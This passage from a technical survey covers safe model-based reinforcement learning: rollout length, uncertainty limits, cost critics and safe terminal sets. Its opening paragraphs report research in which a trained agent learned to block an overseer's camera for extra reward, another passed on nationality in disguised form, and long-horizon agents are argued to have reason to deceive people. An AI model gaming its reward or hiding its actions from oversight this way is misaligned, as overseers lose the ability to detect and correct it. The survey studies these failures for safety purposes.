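Some researchers object that long horizons are themselves dangerous. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a very capable agent that plans far ahead to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to stop people from withholding that reward, including by deceiving them. Because tests are unlikely to reveal this, the paper proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a much milder version of the problem in a small grid world, where an agent must push one box into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. An agent trained to maximise reward over many steps learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. An agent trained only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's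 opinion of each action did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms from the published data that, for one type of learning agent, the cheating rate was 91.5% with the first kind of training and zero with the second. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, in much shorter training runs, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

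The objection applies mainly to looking far ahead for reward. In the MONA experiments, the agent's horizon is short, but the overseer still considers the later consequences of each action. Similarly, a planning agent could compare plans by their reward over ten steps and reject any plan whose 100-step rollout predicts harm. The long rollout would then only rule plans out, so a reward at step 80 would not count in a plan's favor.

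This separation can fail if the agent can influence how the system detects harm. If the tank controller could cover its own level gauge, a plan that did so might pass a check based on gauge readings, and a controller that tried to minimise those readings over a long horizon would have a reason to choose that plan. Training an agent to pass the check carries a similar risk. In a loan-approval experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed model finish each task and used the result to judge the agent's action. The agent again learned to pass on an applicant's nationality in disguised form, which the task was meant to prevent. A long safety rollout also judges an action by a simulated outcome, so an agent trained against it could learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more complete separation,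 in which a system called Scientist AI makes predictions but has no goals of its own.

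## Rollouts that stop where the model is unsure

A model's accuracy varies from place to place. A robot's model may be accurate for 100 steps on a floor the robot has crossed many times, but for only two on an unfamiliar one. Some planners therefore estimate the model's uncertainty at every imagined step and end the rollout when it gets too high. This keeps many false predictions out of the plan. But the agent gets less warning of harm that comes later when a rollout ends early, so the designer has to decide what the agent should assume about the steps it didn't imagine.

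### Rollouts on a fixed schedule

These methods grew out of Janner and colleagues' model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which SMBPO later extended with a penalty for violations. Methods before MBPO started every rollout at the beginning of the task. Because long rollouts were unreliable, researchers often tested on shortened versions of the benchmarks. MBPO starts its rollouts from recorded states, so they can be short.

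To choose the length, Janner and colleagues bounded the gap between a policy's reward in the rollouts and in reality. Their first bound favored a length of zero, which means not using the model at all. It assumed the worst about how the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They then measured this growth and found that it was slower when the model had more training data. After simplification, the part of the revised bound that depends on the length k is proportional to

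γ^k × p/(1 − γ) + k × m

where p is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data and m is the model's one-step error under the current policy. One more step lowers the first term by γ^k × p and raises the second by m, so it is worth adding as long as γ^k × p is larger than m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if m is 90% of p, and 69 steps if m is half of p. If m is larger than p, the best length is zero.

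Engineers set a schedule for rollout length by hand for each task. The baseline in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 25 on the humanoid robot but kept them at 1 step on the two-legged walker. At any point in training, all rollouts had the same maximum length, whether they started in familiar or unfamiliar states.

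### MACURA

Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced the schedule with a test at each step. Their method, MACURA, uses an ensemble of seven networks, each of which predicts the next state as a bell curve. The spread of each curve represents randomness in the world, while disagreement between the networks represents model uncertainty, because the networks tend to agree when trained on plenty of data and differ when trained on little.

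MACURA averages the disagreement over all 21 pairs of networks. When two networks predict bell curves with the same spread σ and means a distance d apart, their disagreement is d²/(8σ²). If two networks predict speeds 0.1 m/s apart, each with a spread of 0.1 m/s, their disagreement is 0.125. With a spread of 0.02 m/s, the same gap gives 3.1, because the two predictions hardly overlap.

MACURA sets the limit from the recorded data. After the first step of each batch of rollouts, it finds the level of disagreement that 95% of the rollouts stay below. It averages this value over all batches so far and multiplies the average by a tuning factor. A rollout ends at the first step that reaches the limit, and MACURA discards that step. It also caps rollouts at 10 steps, because small errors add up even when each prediction is good.

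The tuning factor was 0.3 for the walker and 30 for the hopper. Hopper rollouts could therefore continue until disagreement reached 30 times the level that only 5% of first steps exceed. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose these values to keep learning stable, and a limit that suits learning may be far too loose for a safety check.

MACURA learned much faster than MBPO on most of the five simulated robots, and it often ended with more reward than a model-free method. Part of its lead over MBPO may come from exploration, since the main comparison added random variation to MACURA's actions but not to MBPO's. With the same variation and a carefully tuned schedule, MBPO could keep up on some tasks. These experiments measured reward, so they don't show whether MACURA makes an agent safer.

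### Infoprop

MBPO and MACURA pick one network at random for each imagined step. Disagreement between the networks then looks like randomness in the environment, and its effect accumulates along the rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple random walk, in which the imagined paths soon spread much more widely than the real ones.

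Their method, Infoprop, separates model uncertainty from chance. It merges the networks' predictions into one estimate of the next state, with a variance c for chance, and calculates a separate variance u for the scatter of the networks' means. It then treats a random prediction from the ensemble like a reading from a noisy sensor. The standard formula for such readings gives the variance that remains once the reading is known:

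remaining variance = c × u/(c + u)

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 cm from chance and 1 cm from disagreement between the networks. The remaining variance is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 cm², a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm. If the networks agree perfectly, the remaining variance is zero. Infoprop converts the remaining variance into bits of lost information and adds up the loss along the rollout.

The formula has a drawback when the networks disagree strongly, because the remaining variance can't exceed the variance from chance. In the example, raising the disagreement from 4 cm to 40 cm raises the remaining standard deviation only from 1.8 to 2.0 cm. Unless the networks also predict a wider spread, the measure is almost the same for a doubtful prediction as for a useless one.

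Infoprop ends a rollout when the loss passes either of two limits. The limit for a single step is the 99th percentile of losses on recorded data. The limit for the whole rollout is 100 times the 1st percentile. Infoprop applies both limits to each state variable separately.

On the hopper task, Infoprop's rollouts reached up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and 10 for MACURA, but matched real data more closely. When Frauenknecht and colleagues raised the maximum to 100 steps for all three methods, MACURA's rollouts also drifted away from reality. Checking each step on its own can therefore fail to stop a long rollout that has become useless.

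Infoprop matched or beat MACURA's reward on the main tasks and did much better than MBPO. Its average rollout was much longer than theirs on every main task except the four-legged ant, where rollouts became shorter during training. On the humanoid, it learned more slowly than MACURA and became unstable late in training. The imagined data still looked accurate, so Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm overfitted. On the hopper, a stricter single-step limit improved the data but made learning less stable until they added a standard stabilising technique.

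### A charge for uncertainty

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, don't end rollouts early. Their method, CAP, raises the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. For every imagined step, the planner counts

predicted cost + κ × model uncertainty

and looks for a policy or plan whose discounted total stays within a limit C. Even a step with no predicted harm uses up part of the limit if the model is unsure of it.

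The guarantee holds because a policy's true expected cost is at most its predicted cost plus the model's error at each step, weighted by how much that error could change later costs. If the penalty is at least as large as this weighted error for every state and action, any policy that meets the limit in the model also meets it in reality. The guarantee covers only the expected discounted cost, so a policy that meets the limit can still cause rare accidents or late harm.

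The difficulty is finding a charge that is certain to be large enough. For a world with S states and A actions, Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the model's error is at most

√(S/(8n) × ln(4SA/δ))

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the agent would have to try every action about 13,000 times in every state to bring the bound down to 0.1. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the weight can be as high as 99, which turns 0.1 into a charge of 9.9 per step. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such charges may leave no acceptable policy.

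The practical version uses a rough estimate of uncertainty and adjusts κ after each episode:

new κ = old κ + α × (measured cost − C)

where α sets how fast κ changes. Costs above the limit raise κ, and costs below it lower κ, though never below zero. This version loses the guarantee, because κ may rise only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In small grid worlds, CAP learned without any violations. In harder simulated control tasks, including some with camera images, it needed less real experience and had fewer unsafe episodes than model-free methods. It also did better than versions of itself with parts removed.

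The adjustment can go wrong when hazards are slow. If harm appears only after an episode ends, the measured cost stays low and κ falls, even though the agent may be causing the harm.

### Lookahead that depends on task progress

Before starting a rollout, an agent can also choose how far to look ahead. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on language models. One language model proposes actions, and another serves as the world model, predicting in text what each action would lead to. At every step, the agent chooses how many steps to imagine, from zero to a fixed maximum, based on its estimated progress towards the goal. It then imagines that many steps and reconsiders its next action.

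In one version, the agent chooses the lookahead by reasoning about the task, without extra training. In the other, a small added component learns from expert demonstrations how to choose it. For each expert action, the method tries every allowed lookahead and picks the one that makes the action most probable, after subtracting a penalty for each imagined step. Reinforcement learning then refines the choice, again with a penalty for longer lookahead.

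With the Qwen3-8B language model, the trained version completed 88.6% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. With Qwen2.5-7B, it completed 85.1%, compared with 82.8% for the best competing trained method. The untrained version completed 35.7%, compared with 27.9% for the best competing method without training.

These success rates don't show whether the agents looked further ahead before dangerous actions, and the training could teach the opposite. Suppose a shopping agent has found the right item, and the expert's next action is to buy it. Without lookahead, the agent already gives that action a probability of 95%. Five imagined steps raise it to 99%, which improves the log-probability by 0.04. But the penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.05, so the training label is zero steps. The agent learns not to look ahead just before a purchase it may be unable to undo. In the untrained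 version, the agent is told to look for possible failures in what it imagines, but that can't help if it chooses a lookahead of zero.

### Three rules for the unseen steps

Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar corridor or a ramp it has rarely used. Over 40 steps, it earns 0.8 points per step in the corridor and 1 point per step on the ramp. Beyond step 15, the ramp is too steep for the robot to stand still, and at step 30 it ends in a drop, where the robot loses 100 points. The robot needs two steps to brake. The model can predict all 40 steps in the corridor, but on the ramp the rollout stops after 12 steps because of accumulated uncertainty.

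The designer can choose among three rules for the steps that the model doesn't predict:

- **Ignore them.** The planner compares the average reward of the predicted steps, which is 1 on the ramp and 0.8 in the corridor, so the robot takes the ramp. Replanning moves the 12-step window forward, but the drop doesn't enter it until step 18. The robot's last chance to brake was after step 13.
- **Treat them as harmful.** The planner subtracts 100 points from any rollout that stops early. The ramp scores 12 − 100 = −88 and the corridor scores 32, so the robot takes the corridor.
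- **Require a safe fallback.** The robot may take another step only if the model predicts that it could then brake and stand safely. After step 13 it can still stop at step 15, but after step 14 it would stop on the steep part. It therefore brakes after step 13, goes back, gives up the points it earned on the ramp, and spends the last 10 steps in the corridor.

A harmless ramp, with no steep part and no drop, would look the same in the first 12 steps. The points earned over 40 steps are:

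| Rule | Ramp with a drop | Harmless ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the unseen steps | −70 | 40 |
| Treat them as harmful | 32 | 32 |
| Require a safe fallback | 8 | 40 |

The fallback rule earns more on average than avoiding the ramp if fewer than one such ramp in four ends in a drop. It also keeps the robot safe without predicting the drop, because the robot only needs to predict correctly where it can stop, a few steps ahead. But the rule requires a safe state within reach, and an insulin pump may not have one after giving too large a dose.

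The planner's choice also depends on how it compares rollouts of different lengths. If it compared total rewards instead of averages, it would choose the corridor by 32 points to 12, only because that rollout has more steps in which to earn points. Adding up predicted costs favors the uncertain route, because a rollout that stops early has fewer steps where harm could be predicted.

MACURA and Infoprop come closest to ignoring the unseen steps. They do not penalize reaching an uncertain state, and they use a learned estimate of later reward for what follows. This suits their purpose because the agent has to visit unfamiliar states to improve the model, and Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that penalizing uncertainty can hinder this. A cost critic could add an estimate of later harm, but it too has to learn from data.

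More recent safety work treats uncertain states as harmful. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, which trains a filter to correct the agent's risky actions. The filter learns from long Infoprop rollouts to avoid both failures and uncertain states. As the agent collects data, the model becomes reliable in more places and the filter allows more actions. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit average cost, though it offers no strict guarantee. A related method, UPSi, checks each proposed action by searching for a safe continuation on which the model's predictions stay sufficiently certain.

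CAP would penalize uncertainty on the ramp instead of forbidding it. Suppose the model predicts no drop, but each of the 28 steps after step 12 carries a penalty of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the total is 14, so a limit of 10 rules out the ramp. After a series of harmless trips elsewhere, the penalty weight κ might fall until the penalty is 0.3 per step. The total is then 8.4, and CAP allows the ramp even though the robot has learned nothing new about it.

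### When the networks are wrong together

An overconfident ensemble stops the rollout too late. If the networks agree on a smooth ramp for all 40 steps, the first two rules have no effect, because there are no unseen steps. The fallback rule still works if the model correctly predicts where the robot can stop.

Sometimes the formula for disagreement misses the model's errors. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested MACURA's measure against that of an earlier method, M2AC, on a simulated pendulum, using the same ensemble for both. M2AC compares a randomly chosen network with the combined prediction of the others. Its measure was low in some states where the model was badly wrong, while MACURA's largely followed the real error.

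A better formula doesn't help when the networks agree on a false prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found this problem in world models that compress camera images into an internal state. They trained models on four simulated robot tasks, five times each, and compared 50-step rollouts with what the simulator produced for the same actions. They applied MACURA's disagreement measure to a separate ensemble of five networks. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The models also overestimated reward.

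Berger and colleagues attribute this to rollouts drifting towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree even though the real robot is somewhere else. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from plots of the rollouts, and they call it an observation rather than a firm finding. A single-step limit might still catch a rollout from an unfamiliar state in its first few steps. But in rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew, so the limit would give no warning, much as with the fading obstacles in Kwon and colleagues' driving model.

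### What calibration can repair

A model's uncertainty is calibrated if its predicted ranges contain the true value at the stated rate, such as 90% of the time for a 90% range. Thomas and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the ranges always contain the true value.

Engineers can check calibration on recordings kept out of training. Suppose ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contain only 70%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges have to be about 1.6 times as wide, which makes the variance about 2.5 times as large. If a planner stops when accumulated variance passes a fixed limit, and variance grows by the same amount at each step, this correction moves the stop from step 30 to about step 12.

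The same correction may have no effect on a relative limit. MACURA sets its limit from the model's disagreement on recorded data, so doubling all disagreement also doubles the limit, and every rollout stops where it did before. MACURA depends on disagreement being higher where the error is higher, but in Berger and colleagues' experiments, disagreement fell while the error rose, and rescaling can't reverse that. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and that the models may have to change.

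Engineers could instead measure the error separately after 1, 2, 3 and more imagined steps, and widen the ranges to match. That would account for the average growth of error. But if disagreement provides no useful information about individual rollouts, all rollouts would have to stop after about the same number of steps, much as they do on MBPO's schedule.

Ranges that are well calibrated on familiar recordings may also be wrong in unfamiliar places. To check the ranges on the ramp, engineers would need recordings from ramps that the model had never seen in training. Even when a well-calibrated model correctly stops at step 12, the rollout gives no information about the drop at step 30.

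A rule that ends rollouts when the networks disagree can also fail if the model's state leaves out something that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but require different actions to stay safe. If a driving model doesn't track brake temperature, stopping distances will vary in ways it can't predict. With enough data, the networks can agree on a range of distances that is well calibrated on average but too narrow when the brakes are hot, and the rule won't end the rollout because they agree.

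## Estimating harm after the last imagined step

A car travels at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m away, and its planner simulates one second ahead. If the car keeps its speed, the rollout ends 5 m from the obstacle. If it brakes fully, the rollout ends 8 m away at 9 m/s, and the car can stop within another 6.75 m. Neither rollout contains a collision, so the predicted costs are the same. A cost critic can distinguish the plans because it is a neural network that estimates the total future cost from the last imagined state. If a collision has a cost of 1, the critic should return about 1 for the first plan and about 0 for the second.

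### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually combine a cost critic with a limit on cost, in what they call a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

where E is the average over chance events and b is the limit. SMBPO instead puts harm into the reward as a penalty and sets no limit.

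The standard way to enforce the limit is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the program raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Suppose policy A earns 10 points at a cost of 4, policy B earns 8 at a cost of 1, and the limit is 2. When λ is 0.5, A scores 8 and B scores 7.5, so the agent picks A and exceeds the limit. When λ is 1, A scores 6 and B scores 7, so the agent picks B. λ settles around 2/3, where the two policies score the same. An agent that uses A a third of the time then has an average cost of 2, which meets the limit, although every episode with A has a cost of twice the limit.

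### How SafeDreamer estimates later cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added this method to DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined experience. The world model compresses each camera image, along with information from earlier images, into a list of numbers called a latent state. From that state it predicts the next state, the image, the reward and the cost. Separate critics estimate later reward and later cost.

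A rollout has 15 steps. The agent repeats each action four times, so 15 steps cover 60 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. For everything after that, SafeDreamer relies on the cost critic, which it blends with the predicted costs by a method called TD(λ). (This λ is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the price.) Starting from the end of the rollout and working backwards, it calculates

estimate(sₜ) = cost(sₜ) + γ × [(1 − λ) × critic(sₜ₊₁) + λ × estimate(sₜ₊₁)]

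and at the last state it uses the critic's value alone. With λ = 0, the estimate would use one predicted cost and the critic for the rest. With λ = 1, it would use every predicted cost and the critic only at the end. SafeDreamer sets λ to 0.95, which gives about half the weight to the estimate that uses the whole rollout and spreads the rest over estimates that switch to the critic earlier.

Blending reduces the effect of model errors late in the rollout, but it also weakens a correct prediction of harm if the critic is wrong. If the model predicts a collision ten steps ahead and the critic returns zero everywhere, the collision counts as only 0.58 with SafeDreamer's discount of 0.997.

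### Where the limit enters

One version of SafeDreamer plans as it acts, using a variant of the cross-entropy method that draws 500 action sequences in each of six rounds. To check a sequence against the cost limit, it multiplies the average predicted cost per step by the length of the episode. With a limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the costs in a 15-step rollout must add up to less than 0.03, so a single predicted contact makes the sequence fail the check.

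Huang and colleagues left the critic out of this check to avoid its errors. The check is very strict about harm within the rollout but ignores harm after it. They acknowledge that the planner may fail when it must detect a hazard beyond its horizon. A second version therefore ranks the sequences that pass by subtracting a critic-based estimate of harm, multiplied by a weight. It sets the weight from the harm measured in real episodes, up to a maximum of 0.1. Each unit of later harm can lower a plan's score by at most 0.1, while reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1.

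The third version does no planning when it acts. It trains a policy on 15-step rollouts from recorded states, using the blended estimate and a Lagrangian penalty. The critic matters much more here because the policy can learn to avoid distant harm only through the critic's estimates.

### What the 2023 results showed

Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. The robot receives a penalty, called cost, when it touches an obstacle or enters a marked hazard. According to Huang and colleagues, SafeDreamer was the first algorithm, in 2023, to finish training on these tasks with nearly zero cost using only camera images. The version that acts from a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost. On a racetrack task, its cost was 0.43 per episode, compared with 56.4 for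 DreamerV3, but it earned less reward (25.3 compared with 32.2).

The world model is a more likely cause of the improvement over LAMBDA than the critic, because LAMBDA also had a safety critic, a Lagrangian penalty, 15-step rollouts and, in this comparison, the same limit of 2. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct its camera images, the cost did not fall. A larger latent state also led to lower costs. The critic estimates later harm only from the latent state, so if an obstacle is missing from that state, the critic can't account for it.

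The SafeDreamer paper also tests a planner with a perfect simulator, a horizon of 15 and no critics. The planner struggled to stay safe in PointButton1, where obstacles move, which the paper attributes to the missing cost critic. But the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the planner drew only 150 sequences per round due to slow simulation, and the first version of SafeDreamer also leaves the cost critic out of its safety check.

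### SPOWL: three imagined steps and a critic

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) provide a better test of the critic in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. Their method, SPOWL, imagines only three steps and uses five cost critics to estimate the cost after that. They ran a planner with a fixed cost limit on the same world model, once with the critics and once with only the costs predicted for the three imagined steps.

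Without the critics, the planner could detect violations too late. It stayed safe only with a very low limit on violations, which greatly reduced its reward. Even a limit of 1 per three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in 200 steps. With the critics, the planner was too cautious at first. The policy was unsafe early in training, so the critics predicted many violations for almost every plan and the planner barely explored. Its performance rose only once the estimates fell below the limit. Raising the limit let it explore, but violations rose steeply. The planner therefore needed the critics to stay safe at a reasonable reward, at least with a horizon this short, but they worked poorly with a fixed limit.

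SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with a comparison to its trained policy. It rolls out the policy several times and averages the predicted reward and cost, including the critics' estimates. A plan qualifies only if it is at least as good as the average on both. Before acting, SPOWL also compares the plan's first action with the policy's action, and uses the plan only if the critics' estimates of reward and cost are no worse for the plan's action.

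Latyshev and colleagues also tried using only the planner or only the policy. Planning reduced violations during training when the robot had to push a box, since it could foresee a badly placed box. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, the policy learned much faster. Switching between them did better overall than either alone, and the planner supplied more than 60% of the actions. After 5 million training steps, the results per episode were:

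| Task | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 22.6 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

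SPOWL earned about four times SafeDreamer's reward at a similar average cost. SafeDreamer achieved little in the tasks where it had zero cost, and in AntGoal1 it couldn't start collecting data because episodes could end too early. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, since both methods received distance readings and body sensors instead of images. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) tested SafeDreamer with images on PointGoal1 and measured a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6.

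### Late harm and rare harm

A cost critic normally estimates a discounted total, so late harm counts for less even when the estimate is perfect. For a harm of size 1, the weights are:

| Steps until the harm | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 (SafeDreamer) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.05 |

SafeDreamer's tasks hardly test this weakness. An episode has about 250 decisions, so a harm at the end keeps nearly half its weight.

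In longer tasks, the discount can delay the response until it is too late. Suppose the limit is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and an action guarantees that a harm of size 1 will occur 300 steps later. When the agent chooses the action, the critic correctly returns 0.05, which is within the limit. The estimate rises above 0.1 only when the harm is less than 230 steps away. By then the agent has been in an irrecoverable state for 70 steps. Replanning doesn't help, because the forecast was already correct.

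Discounting is less of a problem for insulin. At five minutes per step, low blood sugar that comes five hours after a dose is 60 steps away and keeps 55% of its weight. If the controller used steps of a tenth of a second, the same event would have almost no weight.

A limit on average cost also allows rare disasters. If 99 episodes in 100 have zero cost and the other has a cost of 200, the average is 2, which meets SafeDreamer's limit. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the usual training methods for constrained problems don't guarantee that any single run is safe, and that their approximations can push the average over the limit. Reported averages don't show how harm is spread across episodes either, since an average cost of 0.5 could mean one brief contact in every second episode or 50 in one episode out of a hundred. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination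 in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2. Each unit of cost is a step spent in a collision or off the road, so this result would not count as success on a real road.

### What the critic has to learn from

A critic can learn to predict harm only from real or imagined examples of it. SPOWL's average cost while training on PointGoal1 was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 units over 5 million steps. That is acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a car. Training inside the world model reduces the number of real accidents needed, but if the recordings lack a kind of harm, the rollouts probably will too.

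Cao and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of safe and unsafe data used to train an agent before it acted. Training on mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that earned high rewards but often broke the safety rule, while training on mostly unsafe data produced a policy too cautious to explore. They attributed both results to poor cost predictions from a model trained on unbalanced data.

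Ju and colleagues warn that a critic may also forget earlier kinds of failure as the policy improves and failures become rare in recent experience. To train their four-legged robot, they store unsafe experience separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. To account for harm that the agent's sensors can't detect, *PIGDreamer* (2025) gives the critics the simulator's full state during training, while the policy receives only what the sensors would show.

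Even with plenty of data, the critic's estimate assumes the agent will keep following its current policy. In the opening example, the critic returns 0 after a second of full braking only if the policy keeps braking. If the policy tends to release the brake at that point, the critic returns 1 for both plans, so its estimates don't favour braking. The critic gives the same estimate for a state where a crash is inevitable and one where the current policy would crash but a better one wouldn't. This is why the planner with a fixed cost limit, which Latyshev and colleagues ran for comparison, barely explored early in training. Conversely, if training makes the policy bolder, the critic's estimates stay too low until it has learned from the new behaviour.

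### FOSP and the chance of ever breaking a rule

FOSP, the method of Cao and colleagues, also estimates the probability that the agent will break a constraint at some later time. They define this probability by scoring each possible future 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, then averaging the scores.

A discounted sum of costs can be the same for a small immediate risk and a certain distant crash. With γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of a crash on the next step and a certain crash 300 steps away both have a discounted cost of about 0.05, although the probability of ever crashing is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. But that probability is the same for one contact as for fifty, so FOSP also keeps an ordinary cost critic. When it trains the policy, it weights reward by the chance of staying safe and later cost by the chance of a violation. The policy therefore mostly learns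 to earn reward in states with a 90% chance of staying safe, and mostly learns to limit the harm and get back to safety in states where that chance is 10%.

The probability of a violation, estimated without a time limit, becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If every policy carries a risk of at least 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance of a violation within 5,000 steps is always over 99%, and the estimate no longer separates careful policies from careless ones. The estimate also assumes that the current policy continues, and the agent has to learn the probability from the same data it uses to train the critic. Some later methods estimate the best outcome any policy could achieve, called a reachability value.

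Cao and colleagues trained FOSP and SafeDreamer on recorded data for 1 million steps, then let them practise for another 500,000. Across five image-based tasks, FOSP averaged a reward of 16.6 and a safety cost of 0.54, against 12.5 and 1.01 for SafeDreamer. The difference in cost comes entirely from PointButton1, where FOSP's cost was 2.1 and SafeDreamer's was 4.5. On the other four tasks, SafeDreamer's average cost was slightly lower (0.13 against 0.15). After removing FOSP's parts one at a time, Cao and colleagues credited the probability estimate mainly with better performance at the same level of safety, and the Lagrangian penalty with keeping the agent within its constraints. The estimate's definition is therefore stronger evidence than these experiments that it protects against harm after the last imagined step.

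They also ran FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach targets around unfamiliar obstacles. In three tasks with 20 tests each, practice reduced the share of tests with a collision from 50–60% to 20–30%.

### Work from 2026

The penalty on harm is now used with larger models too. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it to train robot policies that take images and language as input, with all training done inside a world model that generates video. Other recent work changes what the agent estimates.

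The planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* have a learned estimate of later reward but no cost critic. At every step of the rollout, a network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and the plan may not reduce that distance too quickly. Harm after the rollout counts only as lost reward, because a violation ends the episode. With ten-step rollouts and a safety margin of at least 10 cm, 21% of episodes ended in a violation under the paper's own planner, and 25% under two standard ones. Longer rollouts of 20 and 30 steps were safer for every planner, but each length again had its own world model. In the simpler task, widening the margin from zero to half a metre cut violations from 57% to 7%. In the more crowded task, violations fell from 37% to 13% as the margin widened, then rose to 43% as safe plans became hard to find.

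Between 93% and 98% of the violations came after a plan that had already failed the safety condition in the model. The agent therefore had a warning, but it had no alternative plan to switch to.

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), provides that alternative. It trains the cost critic on a cautious policy that is known to be safe, for example from a simulator, instead of on the policy that is still learning. Before each action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to the critic's estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. If the limit is 2 and the cost so far is 0.8, the agent can take an action with an estimated cost of 0.9 but not one with an estimated cost of 1.4 (ignoring the discount).

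This removes much of the problem with the current policy, because the critic now evaluates behaviour that the agent can fall back on. Like CAP, SOOPER adds a penalty to the predicted harm where the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that if the model is well calibrated and the cautious policy is safe from the start, then with high probability the expected harm stays within the limit in every training episode. They report that SOOPER was safer and more effective than competing methods in simulation, and they also tested it on real hardware.

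The guarantee covers discounted cost, counted from the start of the episode, so it protects the early part of a long task much better than the end. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the worst possible future after step 400 adds only 1.8 to the discounted total. If the agent has incurred no cost by then, the check allows any action, even one that leads to harm at every later step, unless the charge for uncertainty blocks it. A discount closer to 1 postpones this point, to about 6,200 steps with γ = 0.999.

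## Robot arms that must end every plan in a safe state

A cost critic estimates the harm that may follow the last imagined step, and the estimate can be wrong. Control engineers use an older method that avoids this estimate by allowing only plans that end in a safe set, a set of states from which the agent can avoid harm forever. With an exact model and an exact safe set, even a one-step plan is long enough to keep the agent safe. Nobody can compute the exact set for most robot arms, so researchers have recently looked for ways to keep the arm safe with an approximate one.

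### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Engineers also call a safe set a control-invariant set. No state in the set breaks a safety rule, and every state in it has at least one permitted action that keeps the system in the set.

For the car that brakes at 6 m/s², the set contains every state in which the car has room to stop. At a speed of v, the obstacle must be at least v²/12 metres away, which is 18.75 m at 15 m/s. The set is control-invariant because full braking reduces the stopping distance as fast as the distance to the obstacle shrinks. In the first 0.1 seconds of braking from 15 m/s, both fall by 1.47 m. A car outside the set that hasn't hit anything yet is in an irrecoverable state.

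Without the requirement to end every plan in a safe state, the one-second planner began to brake 12 m from the obstacle and hit it at 9 m/s. With the requirement, it still looks only one second ahead, but it can plan to hold its speed for the whole second only if the obstacle is at least 33.75 m away. The car needs 15 m to travel during that second and 18.75 m to stop. If the obstacle is closer, the plan must include some braking. At 18.75 m, only full braking is acceptable, and the car stops just in time.

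### Why the planner never runs out of plans

Requiring every plan to end in a safe state gives the planner recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) outlines the standard proof, which shifts the old plan forward by one step.

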